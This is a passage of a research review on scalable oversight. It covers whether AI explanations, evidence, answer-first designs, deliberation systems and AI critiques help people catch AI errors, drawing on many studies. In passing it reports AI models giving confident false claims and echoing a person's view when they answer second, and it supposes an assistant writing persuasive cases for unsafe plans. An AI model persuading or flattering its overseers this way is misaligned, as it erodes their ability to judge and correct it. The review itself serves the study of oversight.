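The benefit of evidence is less certain than the harm from verdicts. The comparison covered nine kinds of help, so one result this strong (*p* = 0.023) could easily be luck. Evidence was also the kind of help that stopped working in the later round, when the fact-checkers had more practice. In that round, showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their overall accuracy.

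The researchers also tried using the AI's verdict where it was confident and the majority vote of people with evidence everywhere else. This combination was right on 91.3 percent of all the sentences, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 89.3 percent for the same combination with unassisted people. Some of the gain over unassisted people probably came from practice, since many of the people with evidence had taken part before. The combination scored 90.3 percent with people who had practice but no assistance.

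Kim and colleagues found a similar advantage for evidence over explanations. Agreement with Theta's wrong answers fell from 78.2 to 68.2 percent when it gave links to sources but no explanation, but was 76.9 percent when it gave both. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and some took the presence of links as a sign that the answer was credible.

### Fok and Weld's argument

Fok and Weld explain these results by arguing that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. Suppose a person asks an AI whether there is a way through a maze. If the AI only says "yes", she has to trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can trace it and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall, even though finding the route herself might take a long time.

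Even a poor AI is useful when its answers are this easy to check. Fok and Weld imagine someone who sorts images correctly 80 percent of the time, helped by an AI that is right only 10 percent of the time. If she can always tell when the AI is right, she accepts those answers and sorts the other images herself, which raises her accuracy to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82 percent. This assumes that the images the AI gets right are no easier for her than the others.

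A small change to the question can make the same kind of explanation useless. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI has to say which is nearest. A route to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. The person would need to see the shortest routes to all three. Even in the simple maze, a route that runs into a wall doesn't prove there is no way through. Similarly, a single storm can show that the reservoir plan is unsafe but not that it is safe.

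To support the argument, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier studies. In 21, the person and the AI together did not beat the better of the two working alone. In three, they did so with or without explanations. In the other five, they did so with explanations that, according to Fok and Weld, let people verify the answer. The tasks in these five included mazes, quiz questions and factual questions with a supporting passage.

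The table is less decisive than it looks, because Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. In one of the five successes, the trial by Bowman and colleagues, participants sometimes accepted the model's confident false claims, so it is debatable how much they could verify. Unless explanations can be classified before the experiment, it is hard to see what result would count against the argument.

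Still, it fits what happened when people did catch errors. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself. ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said that he died in a Massachusetts town and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. In the study by Kim and colleagues, people were right 30.3 percent of the time when a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation like this, and 16.7 percent when the explanation was consistent. The contradictory explanations helped because they happened to contain something that people could check. Better models will presumably contradict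 themselves less often, including when their answers are wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance, which is how often people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice, by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The explanations showed no sign of helping people tell correct advice from incorrect, but they also did not measurably reduce how often people overrode incorrect advice. Explanations may sometimes bring a small benefit without much harm.

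### What the meta-analyses add

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its answer made no significant difference to either comparison.

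The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. In one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, people identifying birds scored 81 percent, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the AI again 73 percent and the two together only 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, where the AI is usually better at the task than the person.

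The same researchers have since built a meta-analysis that AI agents update as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and again finds that people with AI do better than people alone, but worse than whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. This time, however, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002).

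That is evidence in favour of explanations, but it doesn't show that they improve judgement. As in the early experiments, people may have agreed more often with an AI that was better than they were. Vaccaro and colleagues report no matching improvement over the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, though they do report one for experiments that divided the work between the person and the AI. They call these comparisons exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

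### What an assistant should supply

If the official's assistant writes her a clear, fluent page on why the plan is safe, she will probably become more willing to sign and less inclined to ask questions, whether or not the plan is safe. The assistant could write a persuasive page about an unsafe plan almost as easily as about a safe one. It would do better to show her evidence that could reveal a problem with the plan: the gauge readings, the pages that set the water limits near the hospital, and a flow calculation that she can rerun for a storm she chooses.

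Evidence takes longer to use than an explanation, and many people won't look for it. The assistant may therefore need to show the relevant lines to the person judging its answer instead of linking to a folder of records, since the fact-checkers gained from chosen quotations but not from raw search results. She also has to know enough to use the evidence. A flow calculation, for example, won't help her if she doesn't know what water level would flood the hospital.

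Some decisions depend on predictions that nobody can check in time. Nobody can verify in March that a student will pass in June, however well the AI explains its prediction. In such cases, the AI's record on similar predictions, including how often it was wrong, may be the most useful thing an assistant can give the person judging.

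## Helping people structure their own reasoning

An assistant can also help the judge reason without giving her anything more to verify. It can ask for her view before showing her the AI's answer, ask her questions, set out evidence for and against each option, or find exactly where she and the AI disagree. These methods assume that people often know enough to catch an AI's mistake but stop using that knowledge once they see its answer, as the committees that Shi and colleagues studied may have done.

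### Asking for a view first

Doctors have long used brief interruptions to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that comes to mind. They may work through a checklist, pause before deciding, or rule out one alternative. Researchers call these interruptions cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to advice from AI in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They suspected that people rarely examine each explanation an AI gives, because that takes effort, and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is.

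In one experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the ingredient in about a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first, which they could then change.

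| Help from the AI | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation, shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Suggestion and explanation, with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the rate at which people caught errors, but people with no AI did far better on the same meals. Cognitive forcing did not significantly change overall accuracy. The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, so there is no sign that giving an answer first worked better than waiting 30 seconds.

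People also found the forcing designs more complex. The more they liked or trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. When Buçinca and colleagues scored the whole task, including the choice of replacement, the forcing designs significantly improved error-catching only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

### The heart-sound trial

A trial published in November 2026 tested the answer-first method on work much closer to real oversight. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, had 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The physicians read that the AI advising them had scored 96 percent in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations to simulate a malfunction. The edited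 recommendations were right for 90 percent of the first ten recordings, 60 percent of the next ten, 50 percent of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

Half of the physicians saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each recording. The other half listened, gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could listen again and change their diagnosis. The researchers expected the second group to catch more of the AI's errors.

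In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so physicians' accuracy was also the rate at which they caught its errors. Physicians who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation caught 52.1 percent of the errors, barely better than a coin toss, while those who saw the recommendation first caught 64.6 percent.

The evidence that answering first did harm is weaker. The two groups did about equally well over the whole trial. With 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point gap in the last block has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could be luck. In that block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign of malfunction, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatched pictures from that of the bad advice.

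The accuracy of the physicians' first, unaided diagnoses did not decline significantly over the four blocks, although their confidence in those diagnoses did. In the last three blocks, the physicians were less accurate after seeing the AI's recommendation than in their first diagnoses. Some must therefore have recorded the right diagnosis and then given it up.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96 percent led physicians to doubt themselves when they kept disagreeing with the AI. The physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses fell before their trust in the AI did. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly. The explanation is tentative, but it would account for the failure of a method that relies on people defending their existing views.

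People's first answers are still worth recording. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) points out that a hospital can't tell how often its doctors and its AI fail on the same cases unless it knows what the doctors thought before they saw the AI's answer. In the paper's worked example, doctors are wrong in 9.5 percent of 1,000 cases and the AI in 7.5 percent. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about seven cases. If the hospital finds 15 such cases, the two tend to fail together, and it shouldn't count on either as a check on the other.

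Amoei and colleagues also propose sending each disagreement to a second, independent clinician instead of having the first one reconsider. Nobody has tested their full procedure, but this part makes sense given the heart-sound trial, where first answers were better than revised ones.

The AI, too, needs to commit to an answer before it hears the other person's. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases, in which an AI's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48 percent of the time when the AI answered second and 3 percent when it answered first. An assistant that hears the official's view of the reservoir plan before giving its own may simply repeat hers.

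### Explanations framed as questions

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested having an AI ask a question where it would normally explain. For example, someone might argue that a dam will hold through this year's flood because it held through last year's. An AI would normally explain that the argument fails because this year's flood may be larger. An AI using questions would leave the reader to reach that conclusion by asking, "If the dam held through last year's flood, does it follow that it would hold through a larger one?"

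In an experiment with 210 people, those who received questions were better at recognising logically flawed statements than those who received explanations or no feedback. They were also more eager to check the information against other sources.

Logical arguments suit this method because readers can often spot the flaw from the statement alone. A question is much less useful if answering it takes knowledge the reader doesn't have. If an assistant asks the official whether a spillway can pass 900 cubic metres of water a second, she will have to ask an engineer. A question also hints at where the flaw is, so some of the benefit may have come from the hint rather than the extra thinking. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* gives product designers this kind of question as an example to follow, but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and that designers should test them with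 their own users.

### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects to giving people a recommendation at all. He imagines two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you which decision is right, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never tells you what to do. In a survey during a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

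Most AI advice explains just one answer, and Miller argues that cognitive forcing only delays that explanation. He proposes "evaluative AI", which helps people examine whichever options they choose. In his example, a doctor must decide which of seven conditions explains a mark on a patient's skin. The system highlights three likely ones without saying which it favours. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, it lists the evidence for that diagnosis (the mark's position on the back, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (the mark's asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour).

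The proposal draws on research showing that experts tend to narrow the options quickly by intuition and then look for evidence about each one. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. Those who jumped to a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

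Miller intends this for infrequent decisions with moderate or high stakes, which fits the reservoir plan. He admits that it will probably take people more effort, and that people who ignore an AI's explanations may ignore its evidence too.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version and tested it on house prices. It measures how strongly a fact *x* supports a hypothesis *h* by its weight of evidence:

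log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

If old houses are three times as common among cheap houses as among the rest, the fact that a house is old has a weight of log 3 in favor of a low price. A fact that is rarer among cheap houses has a negative weight. The system adds up the weights to compare the options, treating the facts as independent.

For each of 12 houses, 302 people estimated how likely it was that the price was low, medium or high. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

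| What people saw | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer and the evidence about it | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, with the answer hidden | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence about all three prices, with no answer | 53% | 24% |

People who saw evidence about all three prices also gave the most accurate probabilities. Hiding the AI's answer greatly reduced over-reliance, and evidence about the alternatives also made people less likely to reject correct answers. But the AI was wrong half the time, which gives an advantage to any design that makes people follow it less. No group worked without the AI, so we can't tell whether this help was better than none.

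Another weakness is that the evidence comes from the same model as the answer. If the three prices are equally likely to begin with, adding up the weights reproduces the AI's choice. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and some counted strongly against a high one. The price was high, but everyone in a follow-up group chose medium.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) followed Miller's proposal more closely by letting people decide when to open the evidence, and it included a group without AI. 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. The score is the average squared error of these probabilities, so lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

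People who could open the evidence for and against scored 0.230 on average, where lower is better, which was the worst of the five groups. People working alone scored 0.200, and people who saw only the AI's probability scored 0.173. The differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the evidence did harm, but there was no sign that it helped. Only 57 of the 91 people with access to the evidence opened all of it in every round.

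Kornowicz asked participants how they had decided. Those working alone mentioned about three of the individual's characteristics on average, while those who could open the evidence mentioned 1.6. Some people in the second group may have described using the AI instead of listing characteristics, but the result is still worrying for a method meant to support people's own reasoning.

### Finding the point of disagreement

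Someone who disagrees with an AI's recommendation usually has to accept or reject it as a whole, even if she objects to only one of its reasons. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a system called Deliberative AI that compares the person's reasons with the AI's one at a time. The paper demonstrates it on the question of whether a US university would admit an applicant to a graduate programme.

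The person first sees a profile of the applicant, including test scores, grade average, undergraduate institution and the strength of the recommendation letters. Each item has a slider, which she uses to show how many percentage points she thinks the item adds to or takes from the applicant's chance of admission. Her overall estimate changes as she moves the sliders. She has to submit her slider settings and overall estimate before she sees anything from the AI.

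The AI's estimate comes from a simple statistical model trained on synthetic applications. A standard technique called SHAP divides the estimate among the items in the profile, which produces an AI number for each slider too. The screen shows both sets of numbers side by side. If the person thinks the applicant's grades subtract 5 points and the AI's estimate is that they add 13, the difference is 18, and the system treats any difference above about 15 as a conflict worth discussing.

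A language model, GPT-3.5, then prompts her to defend her number or question the AI's. One participant objected that a grade average of 3.16 was only slightly below average. The language model identifies which item such a comment concerns and what kind of point it makes. The program runs a relevant query on the data, for instance to find where 3.16 ranks among the applicants, and the language model turns the result into a reply. Its instructions keep the reply consistent with the statistical model, which leaves it less room to invent facts. The person can then change her number, keep it, continue the discussion or move on.

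The AI's number can change as well. The language model scores her argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic and evidence, and averages them into a strength *S* between 0 and 1. The system also estimates the AI's uncertainty *U* on the same scale. The AI's new number is

[ (1 − *U*) × AI's number + *S* × person's number ] / (1 − *U* + *S*)

With *U* at 0.4 and *S* at 0.6, the AI's number and the person's count equally, so the AI moves from +13 to +4. Even when the AI is completely certain, an argument with the top score moves it halfway towards the person. The formula cannot move the AI further from her, even when the data show she is wrong.

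A change in the AI's position is weak evidence that the person made a good point, because the statistical model stays the same and a well-written argument for a bad number may score highly. Thirteen of the 48 people who used the system said they were unsure how or why the AI's position had changed.

### The graduate-admissions study

Ma and colleagues compared Deliberative AI with a more conventional system that showed the AI's prediction and how much each item of information contributed to it. With both systems, people made their own prediction first. The 153 participants had all been admitted to a US graduate programme, but none sat on an admissions committee. Each judged four applicants whom the researchers had chosen to be difficult for both people and the AI, and the AI was right about half the time.

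| | Explanation-based system | Deliberative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong (over-reliance) | 65% | 47% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 29% | 32% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 51% | 23% |
| Median time per decision | 33 seconds | 236 seconds |

The differences in accuracy, over-reliance, switching and time were statistically significant. Ma and colleagues argue that the discussion must have done more than cognitive forcing, since both groups answered first. The conversations partly support this. The statistical model added 11 points for applicants from the United States and subtracted 4 for applicants from Asia. Of the 48 people, 15 noticed the bias, including one who asked why an applicant's country should matter.

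However, people using Deliberative AI caught only 53 percent of the AI's errors on a yes-or-no question, and they were not significantly more accurate overall than people working alone. Deliberative AI users typically moved less than a tenth of the way from their first estimate towards the AI's, while people using the explanation-based system moved about halfway. The AI was right only half the time, so people lost little by ignoring it, and the system might have helped mainly by making them stick to their first answers.

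The third row of the table is evidence against that reading. If people had merely become more stubborn, they should also have rejected more of the AI's correct answers, and there was no significant increase in those rejections. This measure is rough, though, because each person saw only about two applicants on whom the AI was right.

It is also unclear which part of the system helped, because people using it spent seven times as long on each decision and the discussion gave them statistics about other applicants that the other group never saw. They trusted the AI less than the other group did and were less satisfied than people working alone. In a pilot with eight or ten applicants, people stopped discussing disagreements after the first three or four and just moved the sliders. The official could not go through several thousand pages this way, but she might be able to do it for the three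 or four assumptions that matter most.

### What the judge has to know already

Asking people to explain their reasoning can only draw out knowledge they already have. The official may remember that the upstream gauges all failed in the same storm nine years ago, which isn't in the planner's data. She will probably mention it if the assistant asks how far she would rely on each gauge. But if the disagreement is about whether a waterlogged embankment will slip, and she has never studied soil, any number she enters will be a guess, however long the discussion, unless the assistant also gives her evidence.

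This roughly limits what the methods can achieve by themselves. If people working alone would catch half of an AI's errors, we can usually expect them to catch at most half when asked for their views first. In the meal experiment, cognitive forcing recovered less than half of what people had lost by seeing the AI's suggestion. Extra reflection may sometimes help people do better than they would unaided, as it seems to have done with Danry's logical arguments, but in that case they could work out the answer from the material in front of them.

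The heart-sound trial showed that knowledge isn't always enough, because a person also needs a reason to trust it over the AI's answer. That may be why people objected so readily to the weight the admissions model gave to an applicant's country. Their objection was about fairness, and a good record of predicting admissions would be no reason to defer to the AI on fairness. A physician who hears a murmur and then sees an apparently excellent AI call the heart normal has much more reason to doubt their own judgment.

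Ma and colleagues recommend their method for cases that are difficult for both the person and the AI, and say they don't know whether the benefits would last with a very accurate AI. The official's planner is already better than she is at most of the engineering, so asking her to estimate water flows would probably achieve little. An assistant should instead ask about her priorities and local facts that may be missing from the planner's data.

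## Pointing out flaws that people miss

When the official doesn't know enough to spot a problem, such as a waterlogged embankment that may slip, the assistant has to point it out. Researchers call this a critique, meaning an AI-written statement of a specific flaw in an answer.

### Why a critique should help

Recognising a flaw is often easier than finding it. A logic problem called 3-SAT gives a long list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 7 is off, or switch 9 is on", and asks for a setting of the switches that meets all of them. Finding such a setting can take a long search, and even checking a proposed one means going through the whole list. But if the critique is that condition 212 fails, anyone can check it by looking at three switches. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, used this problem among others to study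 how well language models criticise their own answers.

Some critiques are much harder to check. Saunders and colleagues give the example of plans for solving climate change. An objection to such a plan may raise a complex economic question, and answering it may require predicting the effects of climate change. Other flaws are spread across the whole plan. All forty reservoirs might keep slightly too little spare capacity, which would make the plan dangerous even though no single page is wrong. If a critique points this out, the official still faces nearly the same question she started with.

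An assistant's critique can also be false. If the person judging a plan can't tell a misleading critique of a good plan from a sound critique of a bad one, the critique doesn't help her judge the plan, and she now has to assess the critique too.

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. In one example from their data, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the summary should have mentioned the video game setting, which a reader could tell from the name "Minecraft Steve".

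Reviewers then listed every flaw they could find in summaries of longer texts. The model had written some of the summaries, and people had written the rest, either honestly or with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to spot. Some reviewers worked alone, and others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

People who saw the model's critiques found about 50 percent more flaws than people working alone. People working alone found a flaw in 54 percent of the model's own summaries, and people with critiques found one in 78 percent. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and some people may have accepted whatever the model suggested. Flaws that writers planted deliberately are a better test, because the writers knew what there was to find. People found 27 percent of these alone and 45 percent with critiques. The writers judged that 73 percent of the flaws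 people reported alone were valid, as were 71 percent of those reported with critiques, so people weren't finding more by lowering their standards.

The task takes at most ten minutes, and even with critiques to help them, people missed more than half of the planted flaws. The instructions told them to read only as much of the text as they needed, which probably left more flaws for the critiques to point out.

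### Telling that an answer is bad and saying why

A model might detect a problem in an answer without being able to state it. To look for this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities:

- producing an answer, measured by the average quality of a single attempt;
- telling good from bad, measured by having the model write two answers and choose the one it rated less likely to be flawed;
- stating what is wrong, measured by having the model criticise both answers, asking people how valid and serious each critique was, and choosing the answer with the less serious one.

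If choosing answers by the model's ratings works better than choosing them by its critiques, the ratings contain something that the critiques leave out. This happened with the summaries, and the gap was about as large in the biggest models as in smaller ones. Ratings also did better on 3-SAT, but critiques did better on adding six-digit numbers and on reading comprehension.

If the assistant rates the reservoir plan as 90 percent likely to contain a serious flaw but names none, the official can send the plan back only by trusting the rating, and the engineers won't know what to fix. The rating may not be based on any flaw the model could describe. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might recognise the writing style of someone who often writes poor summaries, and mark their summary down without having found anything wrong in it.

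Current models seem much better at explaining what is wrong, at least for code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) examined 3,643 cases in which an AI reviewer correctly rejected a program with a planted bug. The reviewer's explanation identified that bug in 99.5 percent of these cases. This figure excludes bugs that the reviewers missed.

### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried critiques on a harder job, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to comment on particular lines. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", so it checked that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get round the check with another folder whose name started the same way. A programmer might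 easily overlook this flaw, but it is obvious once someone points it out.

Training a critic this way requires people who can tell good critiques from bad ones, which is difficult if they don't know what is wrong with the code. Contractors therefore inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each bug as if they had found it in review. They were also asked to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, so that the bugs would be hard to find. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT was trained by reinforcement learning to write the kind they ranked highly.

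The human reviewers used for comparison came from the same pool of contractors, had typically used Python for about five years, and spent around 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's 63 percent of the time.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than those working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They helped mainly by removing bad comments. They often deleted comments and less often added them. Their critiques had fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone.

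Every program in these comparisons contained a known bug, so the comparisons don't measure how often a critique would lead someone to reject sound code. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person agreed in 24 percent of cases that it was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without a critique, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time. Some of that difference probably comes from real flaws that the first contractor missed, but reading a critique may also make people more inclined to find fault.

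### The price of false alarms

Critics that made more claims caught more bugs and also invented more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + *k* × number of passages criticised

A larger *k* favours longer critiques, which miss fewer flaws but contain more false claims. The researchers didn't know which value of *k* would be best for the people using the critiques.

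When few plans are flawed, a critic that catches most flaws can still raise more false flags than real ones. Suppose a river authority receives 100 plans, of which 10 are flawed, and a critic flags 80 percent of the flawed plans and 20 percent of the sound ones. It flags 8 flawed plans and 18 sound ones, so only 8 of its 26 flags are real.

If the official rejected every flagged plan, she would judge 80 of the 100 plans correctly, compared with 90 if she approved them all. To do better than 90, she has to judge at least 19 of the 26 flagged plans correctly, and these may well be the plans she finds hardest. The problem gets worse as the planner improves. If only one plan in 100 were flawed, the same critic would raise about 25 false alarms for every real flaw it caught.

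Of course, approving a plan that floods a town is far worse than sending a good plan back. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, take costs into account when describing the code reviewer that OpenAI built after CriticGPT. They want the reviewer to make the comments with the highest value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

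Suppose a flag takes the official two hours to check and wastes another hour if it is false. If 8 of 26 flags point to real flaws, the chance that a given flag is right is about 0.31. When a real flaw would take 20 hours to repair later, the flag is worth raising, since it saves an average of 0.31 × 20 − 2 − 0.69 × 1, or about 3.5 hours. When the repair would take only five hours, raising the flag loses about 1.2 hours on average, so the critic should not raise it.

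OpenAI let its AI code reviewer miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Programmers changed their code after 52.7 percent of the reviewer's comments, although people sometimes follow a wrong comment or ignore a right one. For checks that only supply a training signal, OpenAI instead tries to catch as many mistakes as possible, since no developer has to read the false alarms.

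False alarms can be hard to count. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) described a systematic tendency for AI reviewers to "overcorrect". The later study of explanations and fixes found a much lower rate of false rejections, with 195 in one condition. Its researchers then rechecked the supposedly correct programs and found that defective ones accounted for all but 58 of those rejections. They did this after seeing the results, so the exact number is doubtful, but some of the "false" alarms were apparently real.

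Experts can sometimes judge each criticism directly. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged 82 to 86 percent of the criticisms from three AI models to be correct, compared with 92 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. No human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and most of those were correct too. This is far better than 8 in 26, but the models could make at most five criticisms per paper, and nearly every scientific paper has something to criticise. Finding a fatal flaw in a plan that is probably sound is much harder.

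### Critics at work

The most encouraging evidence comes from 15 clinics in Nairobi, where an AI tool checked clinicians' own decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits. Some of the clinicians had the tool, which checked their notes as they worked. It showed a green mark if it found no problem, a yellow one for advice the clinician could choose to read, and a red warning that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to independent physicians who reviewed the records.

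The clinics had to work on false alarms first. In early tests, the tool raised red warnings too readily, which the team found may lead clinicians to start ignoring them. An earlier version avoided interrupting clinicians by waiting for them to ask for advice, but they used it in only about 60 percent of visits.

The benefit to patients is less certain. The physicians judged care from written records, and the tool also prompted clinicians to write better records, which may explain part of the improvement. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. This difference could easily be due to chance.

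Critiques helped programmers less. In a controlled experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) asked 29 developers to review programs containing planted problems. When developers started from a ChatGPT review, they kept 89 percent of the issues it raised. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but no more serious ones, and tended to look only at the parts of the code ChatGPT had flagged. Other reviews in the experiment listed every planted problem, but even these saved no time because developers still had to check each comment against the code.

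This is a serious danger for the official, because if her assistant criticises twelve pages, she may spend her two weeks on those and never open the page that matters. Trębacz and colleagues similarly warn that teams may come to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

Judges can also do less of their own checking when they have a critic. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used weaker AI models to judge answers to programming and logic problems. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit of having two models argue at length, but only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge tested the critic's claims. One of the judges that gained nothing did its own checking in at least 67 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 31 percent or less with one. People may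 behave differently, but the fact-checkers who relied too much on an AI's verdict seem to have made a similar mistake.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is easier to judge than an answer, a critique of a critique might be easier still. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. They use "critique" more broadly, to mean a comparison of two answers that ends with the critic's own answer. A second-level critique compares two first-level critiques in the same way, and so on.

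When people did every step themselves, accuracy on one set of maths questions rose from 66 percent for a first answer to 94 percent for a third-level critique. A vote among seven separate answers, which takes about as much work, reached 86 percent, so the critiques had some benefit beyond collecting more opinions.

The researchers then had two AI models, one smaller and one larger, do all the steps before the person's, using questions on which the AI did better than people.

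| Questions and AI model | Person alone | Judging two AI answers | Judging two AI critiques | Judging two second-level AI critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Maths, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Most of the gain came as soon as people saw the AI's answers. After that, accuracy went up and down with no clear pattern, and with 64 questions in each test, a six-point difference could easily be luck. People scored higher than the AI material they were judging in ten of the twelve comparisons, which suggests that they weren't just copying it. But the experiment doesn't show that extra levels help people supervise an AI.

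Extra levels of critique can also carry a mistake upwards. In a separate test without people, the model Qwen2.5 14B compared pairs of its own answers to hard questions. When both answers were wrong, it reached the right answer only 1.1 percent of the time. A person at the top might see several critiques that agree but repeat the same error.

### Noticing what is missing

Critics have particular trouble noticing what an answer leaves out. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. AI models and two commercial reviewing tools then looked for the errors. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions.

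One paper, for example, no longer included its statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took and everyone they excluded. Without it, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about the omission, but no system flagged it.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to catch its 71 errors, and the eleven systems in the results made 3,641 in total, or about 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, and others may have identified real problems in the original papers, but somebody would have to go through them to find out. Pooling the systems catches more errors but also leaves people more comments to check, and the test didn't measure how much work that takes. The 100 errors may also differ from those that researchers really make, and newer models may do better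 than these, which Litvak ran between March and June 2026.

The seven omissions are too few to establish a general rule, but omissions may be hard to catch because they leave a critic no text to examine or quote. CriticGPT had to attach every comment to a passage of the answer, which suits errors in the text much better than omissions. Litvak also cites *AbsenceBench*, a test in which models had trouble identifying what had been removed from a document even when they had the original.

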